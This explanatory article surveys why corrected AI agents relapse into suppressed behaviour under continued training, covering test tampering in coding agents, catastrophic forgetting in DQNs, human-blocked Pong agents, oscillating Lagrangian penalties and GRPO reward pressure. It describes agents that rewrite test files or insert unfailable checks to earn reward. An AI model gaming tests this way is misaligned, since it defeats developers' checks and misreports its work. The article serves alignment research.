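# Why suppressed behaviors return when a corrected agent keeps learning

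## What counts as correcting a behavior, and what counts as its return?

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions, or writes its own text, to complete a task. Most current agents acquire their behavior through training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the agent's outputs improve by some measure. Training can also produce behavior that the developers never wanted. Developers usually respond by training the agent further to stop the behavior, and this further training is called a correction. A behavior is suppressed if a correction has lowered its measured rate, and it has returned if that rate rises again during later training or use.

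Agents usually keep training after a correction. Developers teach them new skills, and outside users often adapt published models to their own data, so the correction has to hold as the agent changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes the researchers' routine as a loop in which they find the unwanted behavior in the agent's outputs, intervene, and watch for new cases.

A coding agent, for example, reads a description of a programming task, edits files, and earns credit when automated tests pass. It can earn the same credit by editing the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a minimal version of this situation with two files. The file solution.py holds a few numbers and a target, and the agent is supposed to fill in an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and reaches the target. The file test.py checks the answer. The agent can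 do the arithmetic, or it can rewrite test.py so that the check always reports success. Rewriting the check is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

Suppose the developers notice the tampering, train the agent until it leaves the tests alone, and then train it on more coding tasks. Commercial developers face a similar situation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that the agent tended toward reward hacking in early experiments, often by finding a published fix instead of writing one. The team added training examples built from these cases, removed leaked solutions from the practice environments, and audited the agent during training.

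### The vocabulary of training

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each output it could choose. For a language model, the policy π(y | x) is the probability of writing answer y in response to prompt x. A correction might cut the probability of a test edit from 30% to 1%, but rarely to exactly zero. A reward is a number that scores an output. In Countdown-Code, the main reward is 1 if the test file reports success and 0 otherwise, whether or not the arithmetic is right.

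Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each successive word in them. To correct the coding agent this way, developers would collect transcripts in which a programmer or another model solves the task without changing the tests.

Other methods train a model on comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the method it is named for (RLHF) in three steps. Developers train a model to follow requests, fit a second model (the reward model) to people's judgments of which answers are better, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses a fixed set of answer pairs to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers both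 probabilities, the rejected one by more, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to behavior that appears in neither answer. A developer who uses DPO to correct tampering would therefore want to check what behavior replaced it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the method in most of the coding experiments below. The agent writes several answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage A for each answer relative to its group:

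$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a hard task. Three are honest and fail, while one rewrites the tests and passes. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Advantages are calculated from the rewards alone, so the tampering attempt gets about +1.73 and each honest failure about −0.58. The update therefore makes tampering more likely and honest attempts less likely.

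Many training runs also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, a fixed copy that usually dates from the start of the run. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a larger β keeps the agent closer to the reference model. The penalty discourages a corrected agent from returning to tampering if the reference model is the corrected agent itself, but pushes it back toward tampering if the reference model is an older copy that still tampers.

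Training is on-policy when it uses outputs from the current version of the agent, and off-policy when the outputs come from an older version, another model or people. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes GRPO as on-policy and DPO as off-policy, and SFT on other people's transcripts is off-policy too. Lambert points out, however, that large systems generate answers on some machines while other machines update the model, so "on-policy" data usually come from a slightly outdated version. Specialists in preference training also use the term loosely for answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

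Online learning, which can be on-policy or off-policy, means that training continues while the agent is in use, on data from that use. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) is about such agents, which modify their weights after deployment. A coding agent that trained every night on its own sessions with customers would be learning online and roughly on-policy. Training on code the customers had written by hand would still be online, but off-policy.

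### What a correction can change

SFT on honest transcripts makes tampering less likely, but the agent keeps the skill, and some other prompt may bring it out. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary safety training as discouraging a model from using an ability on common inputs while leaving the ability intact.

Removing the ability is more ambitious. Lee and colleagues' standard is a model trained from scratch on data with everything about the ability filtered out. This works for a body of knowledge, such as Korean in one of their experiments, but poorly for test tampering, because an agent that can edit solution.py can also edit test.py, and developers want it to still be able to edit files.

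Developers can also remove the incentive, by locking the test files or repairing the tests so that tampering earns no reward. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a second model to patch each exploited task during GRPO training. One run began with an agent that earlier training had already taught to cheat. Its cheating rate on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to 0% within two steps of the repairs. The rate counts only cheating that passes the tests, so the sudden fall may show little more than that the exploits had stopped working. At the end of the run, the same agent still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts on separate tasks with unrepaired tests. An agent trained with repairs from the beginning never cheated on those separate tasks, which suggests that removing the incentive can prevent an agent from learning to cheat but may not stop one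 that already has.

In a smaller example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), agents in a hardened coding environment still tampered with the tests, even though tampering was no longer associated with success. Attempts that involved tampering succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with about 60% for all attempts.

### What the agent trains on next

The most severe later training uses examples of the suppressed behavior itself, such as transcripts of test tampering. This can be deliberate or accidental. Khalifa and colleagues had a stronger model write the transcripts for their SFT stage, and it occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. They then kept every transcript that passed the tests, as is common practice, so successful cheating made up about 1.2% of the final dataset.

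Unrelated data, such as mathematics problems or legal documents, contain no tampering, so if the behavior returns, it must be a side effect of the changes to the weights. When the agent is trained on its own outputs under a reward, tampering enters the data only if the agent produces some, and whether it then becomes more common depends on what the reward reinforces.

A result from one of these settings may not hold in another. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) judges a suppression method by its immediate effect, its durability and its harm to other abilities. It compares later training on the behavior's own data with later training on unrelated data. A 20-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions 29.5% of the time. SFT on safety examples cut the rate to 3.8%. Training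 on a further 18,000 examples of insecure code then raised it to 14.8%, whereas training on reasoning problems hardly changed it.

Training on unrelated data can even reduce a behavior that correction failed to remove. He et al. also trained a smaller model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. Correction with GRPO left the cheating rate at 74.8% and damaged the model's general accuracy. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the cheating rate was 5.2%. These tests did not include later training that rewards the model for its own outputs, so they don't show how a corrected coding agent would behave after another round of GRPO.

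### Return or fresh learning

Suppose tampering climbs from 1% to 40% during such a round. This is a return by definition, but the increase alone doesn't show whether the agent recovered something the correction had left in place or learned to tamper as any agent would have under the same reward. A more thorough correction might help in the first case, but in the second the problem is mainly the tests.

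The rate of a behavior at the start of a training round doesn't show whether the behavior has been corrected. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning and no prior fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat. They then gave the resistant models SFT on the dataset with 1.2% cheating and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating again began near zero, but this time most of the models learned to cheat, typically within 100 steps, and in two of them the rate peaked at 80 to 90%. The researchers had exposed these models to cheating, not corrected them, but the same problem applies to a corrected agent because models with very different training histories can all start near zero.

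The form of the cheating can suggest where the model learned it. One model whose SFT data included cheating almost always rewrote test.py, much as the cheating transcripts did. A model that learned from reward alone instead changed the target number in solution.py. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

Whether a behavior has returned also depends on how narrowly it is described. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to their own tests and trained them with GRPO. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they added checks that their own code then failed. They shifted to honest attempts until about step 25, earned little reward on the harder problems, and went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail. Rewriting the tests therefore returned,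 but the narrower behavior of rewriting them with new checks died out and another exploit replaced it. The case falls just outside the strict definition of a return because low reward, not a deliberate correction, suppressed the behavior, although the course of events looks the same.

A better test compares the corrected agent with one that never had the behavior. Both receive the same later training, and the researcher counts the steps T that each needs to reach some chosen rate. Faster learning by the corrected agent is called savings, which one can express as a fraction:

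$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{never}} - T_{\text{corrected}}}{T_{\text{never}}}$$

If the agent with no history of tampering needs 500 steps to reach a 50% tampering rate and the corrected agent needs 200, the savings are 60%. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that had lost an earlier language, counted steps in this way. It measured performance every 100 steps and interpolated to find when a model crossed the threshold. The view that lost performance need not mean lost knowledge goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), which also cites reports of savings in neural networks from the late 1980s.

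The comparison depends on how closely the two agents are matched, and Zhou's experiment with invented facts shows how much care that takes. Some copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned a fact. Control copies saw the same names, possible answers and formats but never the fact, and others learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which weakened what they had learned earlier, before being taught the original fact. Copies that had once known the fact learned it faster than the controls, and Zhou estimates that they needed about 18% fewer updates than learning it afresh. Copies that had learned the wrong answer had no such advantage over the controls, which suggests that familiarity with the question alone doesn't explain the gain. The effect is modest and comes from one small model. Forgetting was also incomplete, although the advantage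 remained after adjusting for what the model still remembered.

For the coding agent, a fair control would be an agent that had spent just as long on tasks with editable tests and never tampered with them. Lee and colleagues made this type of comparison for suppressed abilities and found that a model could match the outputs of one that never had the ability, yet relearn the ability faster than the other model learned it. For a commercial model that has read much of the web, it may be impossible to find a control that has never been exposed to test tampering.

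### Terms from extinction research

Psychologists have long studied similar returns in animals. A rat that hears a tone before each electric shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, a process called extinction. The freezing can return after extinction. For this reason, according to *The computational nature of memory modification*, it is widely accepted that classical theories were wrong to treat extinction as unlearning. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* lists three kinds of return: spontaneous recovery, which happens with the passage of time alone; renewal, which happens when the animal hears the tone outside the setting where extinction took place; and reinstatement, which follows a reminder such as a mild shock.

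AI researchers have started to borrow this language, and Lu and colleagues present their repair method as a form of extinction. An agent that stops cheating on repaired tasks but still cheats on others looks like renewal, and one that relapses after a few examples looks like reinstatement. These similarities don't show that the mechanisms are the same. Even in animals, the three kinds of return may work differently. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, a study of aging mice, cites evidence that damage to one brain structure can abolish reinstatement and spare the other two. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* adds that very intense extinction may erase a memory after all. Spontaneous recovery has no obvious counterpart in a language model, because the model's weights do not change while it is unused.

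## Do reinforcement learning agents repeat mistakes they had learned to avoid?

Some early evidence that continued training can undo a correction comes from agents that played simple games. The agents learned to avoid a disastrous move, kept training under the same rules, and made the move again.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, studied this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), a method known for its success at Atari video games. A DQN estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After a move from state s to state s′ that earns reward r, training nudges Q(s, a) toward a target y:

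$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The number γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A neural network produces all the estimates. The agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. The buffer usually has a fixed size, so new experiences eventually replace the oldest.

To show how this can go wrong, the researchers invented a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes upward to the right. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the current position. If the player goes past either end, they fall off and the episode ends. A simple solution is to move right when below some point near the top and left when above it.

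The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling off the hill, but with further training it began always moving right and fell off again. In Lipton and colleagues' explanation, the agent falls often early in training, so the buffer contains many falls and the network learns that moving right near the edge is bad. The agent then stays away from the edge, and new experiences from the safe part of the hill gradually replace the falls in the buffer. The network still estimates values near the edge, but no training examples from there correct those estimates, and every update for the safe part can shift them. On the safe part, going higher has always brought more reward. Once the estimates near the edge have shifted far enough toward favoring going higher there too, the agent walks off the hill.

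A harsher penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the buffer discards the penalty along with the fall. Keeping every experience only delays the problem. If an agent falls 1,000 times in its first 100,000 moves and never again, falls make up 1% of its data after those moves but only 0.01% after 10 million.

Lipton and colleagues found similar behavior in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either edge of the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

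### Why a lookup table does not forget this way

The simplest kind of Q-learning uses a table instead of a neural network. The table stores a separate number for each combination of state and action, and updating one entry doesn't change the others. If the agent learns that stepping right at the top of a hill is disastrous, that entry keeps its value until the agent takes the same step again.

In a neural network, the same weights produce the estimates for every state. This lets a DQN handle a video game, which has far too many possible screens for a table, but it also means that training on one screen changes the estimates for others. An agent with a table doesn't forget a lesson through lack of practice, though it can still repeat a mistake if it takes random actions to explore or if the rewards change.

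### Keeping the dangerous examples

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, is to store the lesson somewhere that the agent's success can't erase it. They train a second network, the fear model F, to predict how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of moves. When a catastrophe occurs, the states just before it go into a danger buffer, which the agent keeps permanently. Half of the fear model's training examples always come from that buffer and half from a buffer of safe states, however rare catastrophes have become. The model's prediction then reduces the target for the main network:

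$$y_{\text{fear}} = y - \lambda F(s')$$

In Adventure Seeker, with a penalty weight λ of 40 and a fear model that predicted danger up to five moves ahead, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. This is one of the clearer cases of a correction lasting while an agent continues to learn. The method can make an agent too cautious, but the researchers prove a limit on the lost reward. If the fear model is accurate, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, the agent loses at most λε in average reward. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04.

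The method requires a person or program to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. The warning must also begin a suitable number of moves before the catastrophe. In Cart-Pole, five moves were too few because the pole was often past saving by then, so the researchers extended the warning to 20. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives and scored higher than ordinary DQNs. In Seaquest, another Atari game, they also scored higher but lost lives at a rate similar to that of ordinary DQNs, perhaps because they had found a strategy that traded lives for points.

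Lipton and colleagues also tried training an ordinary DQN on catastrophic states more often than they would come up by chance. This did no better than the ordinary method, so the shortage of catastrophes in the training data is probably not the whole problem. They conclude that the agent needs the idea of a danger zone. The extra training may have failed to help because the moves leading up to a disaster also disappear from the data, and replaying the disaster doesn't bring them back.

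### Switching off learning in Pong

The agents in the hill and pole tasks failed repeatedly, but that doesn't prove that continued learning was responsible. DQNs take some actions at random to explore, and random actions can cause accidents too. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) separated these two possible causes.

"Trial without Error" (Saunders et al., 2017) trained agents to play Pong and counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in ordinary Pong, but it served as a simple stand-in for a dangerous action. For about four hours, a person watched the agent, blocked each attempt to enter that area, and penalized the agent for trying. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking.

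In a comparison run, the researchers removed the block but kept the penalty, which was larger than the total reward available in an episode, so the forbidden move was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate leveled off above zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent still attempted the forbidden move. They compared an agent that was still learning with one whose weights they had frozen by setting the learning rate to zero. They also compared the agent's usual policy, which samples each action from its probabilities, with a deterministic version that always takes the most probable action.

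| Attempts per episode (standard error) | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Random choice was probably not the main cause, because the deterministic agent attempted the forbidden action more often while learning than the stochastic agent did, about once every 13 episodes compared with once every 83. Freezing the weights reduced attempts in both versions and eliminated them in the deterministic one. Long after the learning agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to the forbidden action continued to move between about one in a billion and 0.3.

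If the probability of an action is one in a billion, the agent will almost never try it, so it will almost never receive the penalty. During the four hours of human supervision, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, after some 200,000 frames, the rate was about one in 100,000. Meanwhile, every update for ordinary play could change the probability of the forbidden action, and when it had risen far enough, the agent tried the action and received the penalty again.

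This may also explain why the deterministic agent did worse. An agent that samples its actions will sometimes try the forbidden one while its probability is still fairly low, and the resulting penalty can reverse the drift early. A deterministic agent isn't penalized until the forbidden action has become its first choice. Saunders and colleagues did not test this idea.

The experiment covers one simple catastrophe in one game. Freezing also preserves whatever policy the agent has at the time, so an agent frozen when the probability was 0.3 would presumably have kept trying the forbidden action. Still, the result extends Lipton and colleagues' account, because the Pong agent used A3C, an on-policy method with no replay buffer. A corrected agent can therefore forget what it learned to avoid even when it has no buffer from which the relevant examples could be dropped.

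### What later experiments found

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often ordinary training changes the action that DQN-type agents rank highest in each state of several Atari games. A single update, based on a tiny sample of experience, changed the top-ranked action in roughly 10% of all states. When the researchers informally asked more than 50 specialists how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states. Over a full training run of 10 million updates, the top action in each state changes about a million times on average.

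By contrast, when standard planning methods solved small problems with a table, the best action in a typical state changed about once in total. Churn in the DQN continued when Schaul and colleagues fixed the training data, and also when they replaced the agent's shifting targets with observed returns. Of the changes they tried, only freezing most of the network and training a simple linear layer on top reduced churn sharply, which fits the explanation based on shared weights. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) similarly defines churn as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states outside the current training batch.

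Most of these changes in preferred action, known as churn, are probably harmless, since the agents' scores stayed level. They are also partly useful because they lead an agent to try new things. In many games, agents could learn well without deliberate random exploration, but their performance often collapsed when the researchers removed both the random actions and the effect of churn on behavior. Schaul and colleagues did not look specifically at suppressed behaviors, but their results show that a network constantly changes its preferred action in states it isn't training on. Churn was lower when the agent's estimated values for its best and second-best actions were further apart, which suggests a correction may be easier to undo if it only narrowly changes the agent's preference.

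The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which a copy of a high-performing agent continued to train on games played by a fixed version of itself. Although the data came from an excellent player, the copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed. Its training data never included the results of its own new mistakes. In on-policy learning, an agent trains on its own play and is penalized again when it relapses, so it can correct a relapse that earlier training failed to prevent.

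A replay buffer can prevent the lapse as long as it holds the right examples. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four different angles, one angle after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, an on-policy method, and Drama, which learns a model of its surroundings, lost most of their ability at the first angle soon after moving to the second. A third method, SAC, trained from a buffer of one million steps and kept the old skill until around step 1.25 million. By then, new experience had overwritten about half of the data from the first angle, though the rest still made up roughly a quarter of the buffer.

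The parking experiment measured the loss of a skill rather than the return of a suppressed behavior. The researchers also changed the task themselves, whereas in Adventure Seeker the agent's own success removes the old data. The parking result still supports the idea that a lesson lasts while its examples remain in training. When the researchers mixed all four angles throughout training, the agents reached success rates close to those of agents trained on a single angle, so the networks had enough capacity for all four skills.

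Nolle and colleagues also tried to protect the old skills without keeping old data, by adding elastic weight consolidation to PPO. This method estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones. Without it, the success rate on earlier angles fell by an average of 90 percentage points between the end of training on each angle and the end of the whole sequence. With the method's best settings, the success rate still fell by 76 points.

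In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions from one update to the next. In their experiments, they found forgetting in every deep learning setting they tested, including reinforcement learning. They also prove that exact Bayesian inference, which revises every probability exactly as the evidence warrants, does not forget in this sense.

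### Penalties that relax when violations stop

In the work on intrinsic fear and in the Pong experiment, the researchers chose the size of the penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the penalty during training, which creates a second way for an avoided behavior to come back.

The designers first define a cost, such as the number of times a robot touches a hazard, and a limit d on the expected cost per episode. The agent should earn as much reward J as possible while keeping its cost J_C at or below d. A common approach combines the two into a single score, J − λ(J_C − d), and trains the agent to raise it. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the penalty weight λ:

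$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The constant K_I sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while the agent stays below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations that can fall once the policy has become cautious.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, K_I is 0.01 and the agent's cost is 45. The penalty weight λ rises by 0.2 per round, and eventually the agent becomes more careful. λ keeps rising until the cost comes down to 25, so λ is highest at that point. The agent therefore keeps getting more careful, and its cost falls to, say, 5. Now λ drops by 0.2 per round, reward begins to outweigh the penalty, and the cost climbs. λ keeps falling until the cost passes 25 again. Because λ is then at its lowest, violations can continue for a while before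 the penalty is large enough to stop them.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The penalty in effect adds up all past violations, and the researchers found that it lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as badly tuned controllers of this type often do. For the simpler case in which the cost must equal the limit exactly, the agent's parameters x follow the equation of an oscillator:

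$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0$$

Here g(x) is how far the cost exceeds the limit, ∇g is the direction in which the cost increases fastest, and α is how fast the penalty adapts. The equation resembles that of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the agent back toward the limit, and A acts as friction. With too little friction, the agent repeatedly swings past the limit.

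To damp the oscillations, Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the standard penalty, which responds only to the accumulated total of past violations. One term depends on the size of the current violation, and the other responds when the cost is rising, before it reaches the limit. Engineers call this combination proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. In tests on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the standard penalty let costs oscillate or overshoot in most of the environments. In a difficult task for a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the swings at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200, and the robot still earned good rewards. Making the standard penalty adjust faster also removed the swings in cost, but it made the penalty weight λ swing between extremes and reduced the robot's reward.

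Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the standard penalty, even after considerable tuning. In a simulated car task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had higher costs with PID. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of standard tests for this field, notes that badly chosen PID settings can themselves make the penalty oscillate.

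*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which delay makes the penalty alternately too weak and too strong. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty that estimates outside disturbances to the agent's cost and compensates for them, while gradually tightening the limit. In a simulated racing task, an agent trained with PPO violated its limit 81% of the time with the standard penalty, 72% with PID and 47% with the new method, though results varied widely between runs. With TD3, another learning algorithm, the rates were 75%, 73% and 71%. These rates cover all of training, so they include violations from before the agent had learned to be safe as well as later returns to unsafe behavior.

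An adjustable penalty can cause these cycles even when there is no neural network to forget. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) generated a small problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which the reward conflicted with the safety limit. Their agents used tables, so they could not forget in the way a DQN does. With the standard adjustable penalty, the agent still kept violating the limit for as long as training continued. Changing the learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller. In Pong, the agent relapsed even though the penalty never relaxed. Either forgetting or a falling penalty alone can therefore bring back an avoided behavior, and an agent with a neural network and an adjustable penalty is exposed to both.

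Many of the mathematical guarantees for these methods concern averages, so they can hold even while the agent keeps cycling. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent that is unsafe in every other episode can have an average violation of zero if it is cautious enough in between. They damped the swings by pulling λ slightly toward zero at each step and rewarding the agent for keeping its choices varied. They also proved that the share of episodes with violations above any given size shrinks toward zero with training. Halving the proven bound takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes, but the method did better than that in simulation.

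Developers usually deploy the last policy from training, and a good average during training is weak evidence that this policy is good. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this by penalizing the square of the violation and restricting how far λ can fall when the agent is comfortably within its limit. They prove that the final policy approaches the best safe one in the tabular case and for a simple class of larger policies. For neural networks, they report experiments instead of a proof, and the method performed about as well as strong existing ones.

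All of these cycles depend on a limit above zero. If the developers of a coding agent want no test tampering at all, they can set the limit d to zero. The agent's cost can then never be below the limit, so λ can never fall under the standard rule. This removes the cycle caused by the penalty, but it may make the agent overcautious. The agent will still lack evidence that tampering is penalized, because a well-corrected agent rarely tampers and so rarely receives the penalty.

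## How does reward bring a rare behavior back?

A suppressed behavior can return because the network drifts back to it or because an adjustable penalty weakens. It can also return because it still earns more reward than the alternatives, a cause called reward pressure. How quickly reward pressure brings the behavior back depends on how rare the correction made it and on which algorithm does the later training.

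### A model with two options

Suppose a corrected coding agent faces one task and can either tamper with the tests, with probability p, or make an honest attempt, with probability 1 − p. Tampering earns D more reward on average. If tampering always passes and honest attempts pass 30% of the time, D is 0.7. One adjustable number z, the log-odds of tampering, determines the policy:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

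A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a z of about −4.6, and 0.0001 to about −9.2. This is an illustration that isn't fitted to any agent, since a real agent has billions of weights and countless possible outputs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simplification to study GRPO, with good and bad answers as the two options.

Policy gradient methods change z in proportion to how much a small increase in z would raise the expected reward. The expected reward is pD plus a constant, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). With a learning rate h, this gives:

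$$\frac{dz}{dt} = hD\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = hD\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The factor p(1 − p) enters twice, once because the agent rarely tampers, so tampering contributes little to the average update, and again because a given change in log-odds barely moves a probability already close to zero. The first effect also holds for any number of actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the update for each action as the learning rate times the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward.

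### How long the climb takes

Integrating the second equation gives the time for p to climb from its starting value to one half:

$$T = \frac{1}{hD}\left[\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

The climb takes about 108/(hD) updates from p = 0.01 and 10,017/(hD) from p = 0.0001. If h is 0.1 and D is 1, those are roughly 1,080 and 100,000 updates. About 99% of the longer climb passes before p reaches 1%, so developers measuring the tampering rate would see almost no tampering for most of the run and then a rapid rise.

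The natural gradient is a variant that measures step size by how much the policy changes rather than how much the parameters change. In this model it cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the update to z, so z rises at the constant rate hD. The climb takes ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 4.6 from p = 0.01 and 9.2 from p = 0.0001, so making the behavior 100 times rarer only doubles the time.

GRPO falls in between. The standard deviation in its advantage formula is D√(p(1 − p)) for a very large group. The climb then takes:

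$$T = \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{2(1-2p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is about 20/h when p starts at 0.01 and 200/h when it starts at 0.0001. The formula matches the one Rad and colleagues derive for a perfectly accurate grader. It doesn't depend on D, so tampering that earns slightly more reward returns as fast as tampering that earns much more, as long as nothing else makes the rewards vary.

In practice, however, groups are small, which limits the advantage a rare behavior can get. In a very large group, a tampering attempt at p = 0.0001 would get an advantage of about 100. In a group of eight, a single successful tampering attempt gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, however rare tampering is. Averaging over all possible groups of eight gives climbs of about 44 and 3,790.

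| Time for p to reach one half (D = 1, in units of 1/h) | From p = 0.01 | From p = 0.0001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 108 | 10,017 | 93 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 44 | 3,790 | 87 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Natural gradient | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2 |

The benefit of suppressing a behavior further therefore depends on the algorithm. If a correction lowers tampering from 1% to 0.01%, tampering takes about 90 times as much training to return under plain policy gradient or small-group GRPO, but only twice as much under the natural gradient.

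Differences between real algorithms may be smaller than the table suggests. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning under mild conditions, but in their experiments with models of about 7 billion parameters, different ways of normalizing rewards were statistically indistinguishable. But they trained on mathematics problems, where the model presumably found many of the answers often enough to learn from them. The table covers the much rarer case where the model almost never finds them.

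The figures for the natural gradient also assume that the algorithm is given the average reward of both options. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the agent learns from its own samples instead, the natural gradient can lock onto a worse action and never recover. It raises the probability of whatever action the agent happened to sample, which makes the agent sample that action again. Plain policy gradient is slower but doesn't get stuck this way. A corrected agent that mostly samples honest attempts might therefore become locked into honesty, so 9.2 is closer to the fastest plausible return than to a forecast.

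*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled version of plain policy gradient eventually settles on the highest-reward action at any constant learning rate. So if tampering gets the most reward and still has some probability after a correction, training will eventually bring it back, although this can take a very long time.

### When there are more than two options

A third action can slow a rare behavior's return far more than rarity alone. In an example from Mei, Xiao and colleagues, three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses the worst action 94% of the time. If the best action starts at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the policy is close to optimal within 100 updates. If those two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from the middle action, and the best action becomes less likely for a while.

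In a coding agent, the middle action might be a partial fix that usually passes the tests. Tampering could then stay rare for thousands of updates, or become rarer, even though training ultimately favors it. Problems that require a sequence of decisions can take far more updates. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives examples where the number of updates grows exponentially or faster, even when the algorithm has exact gradients.

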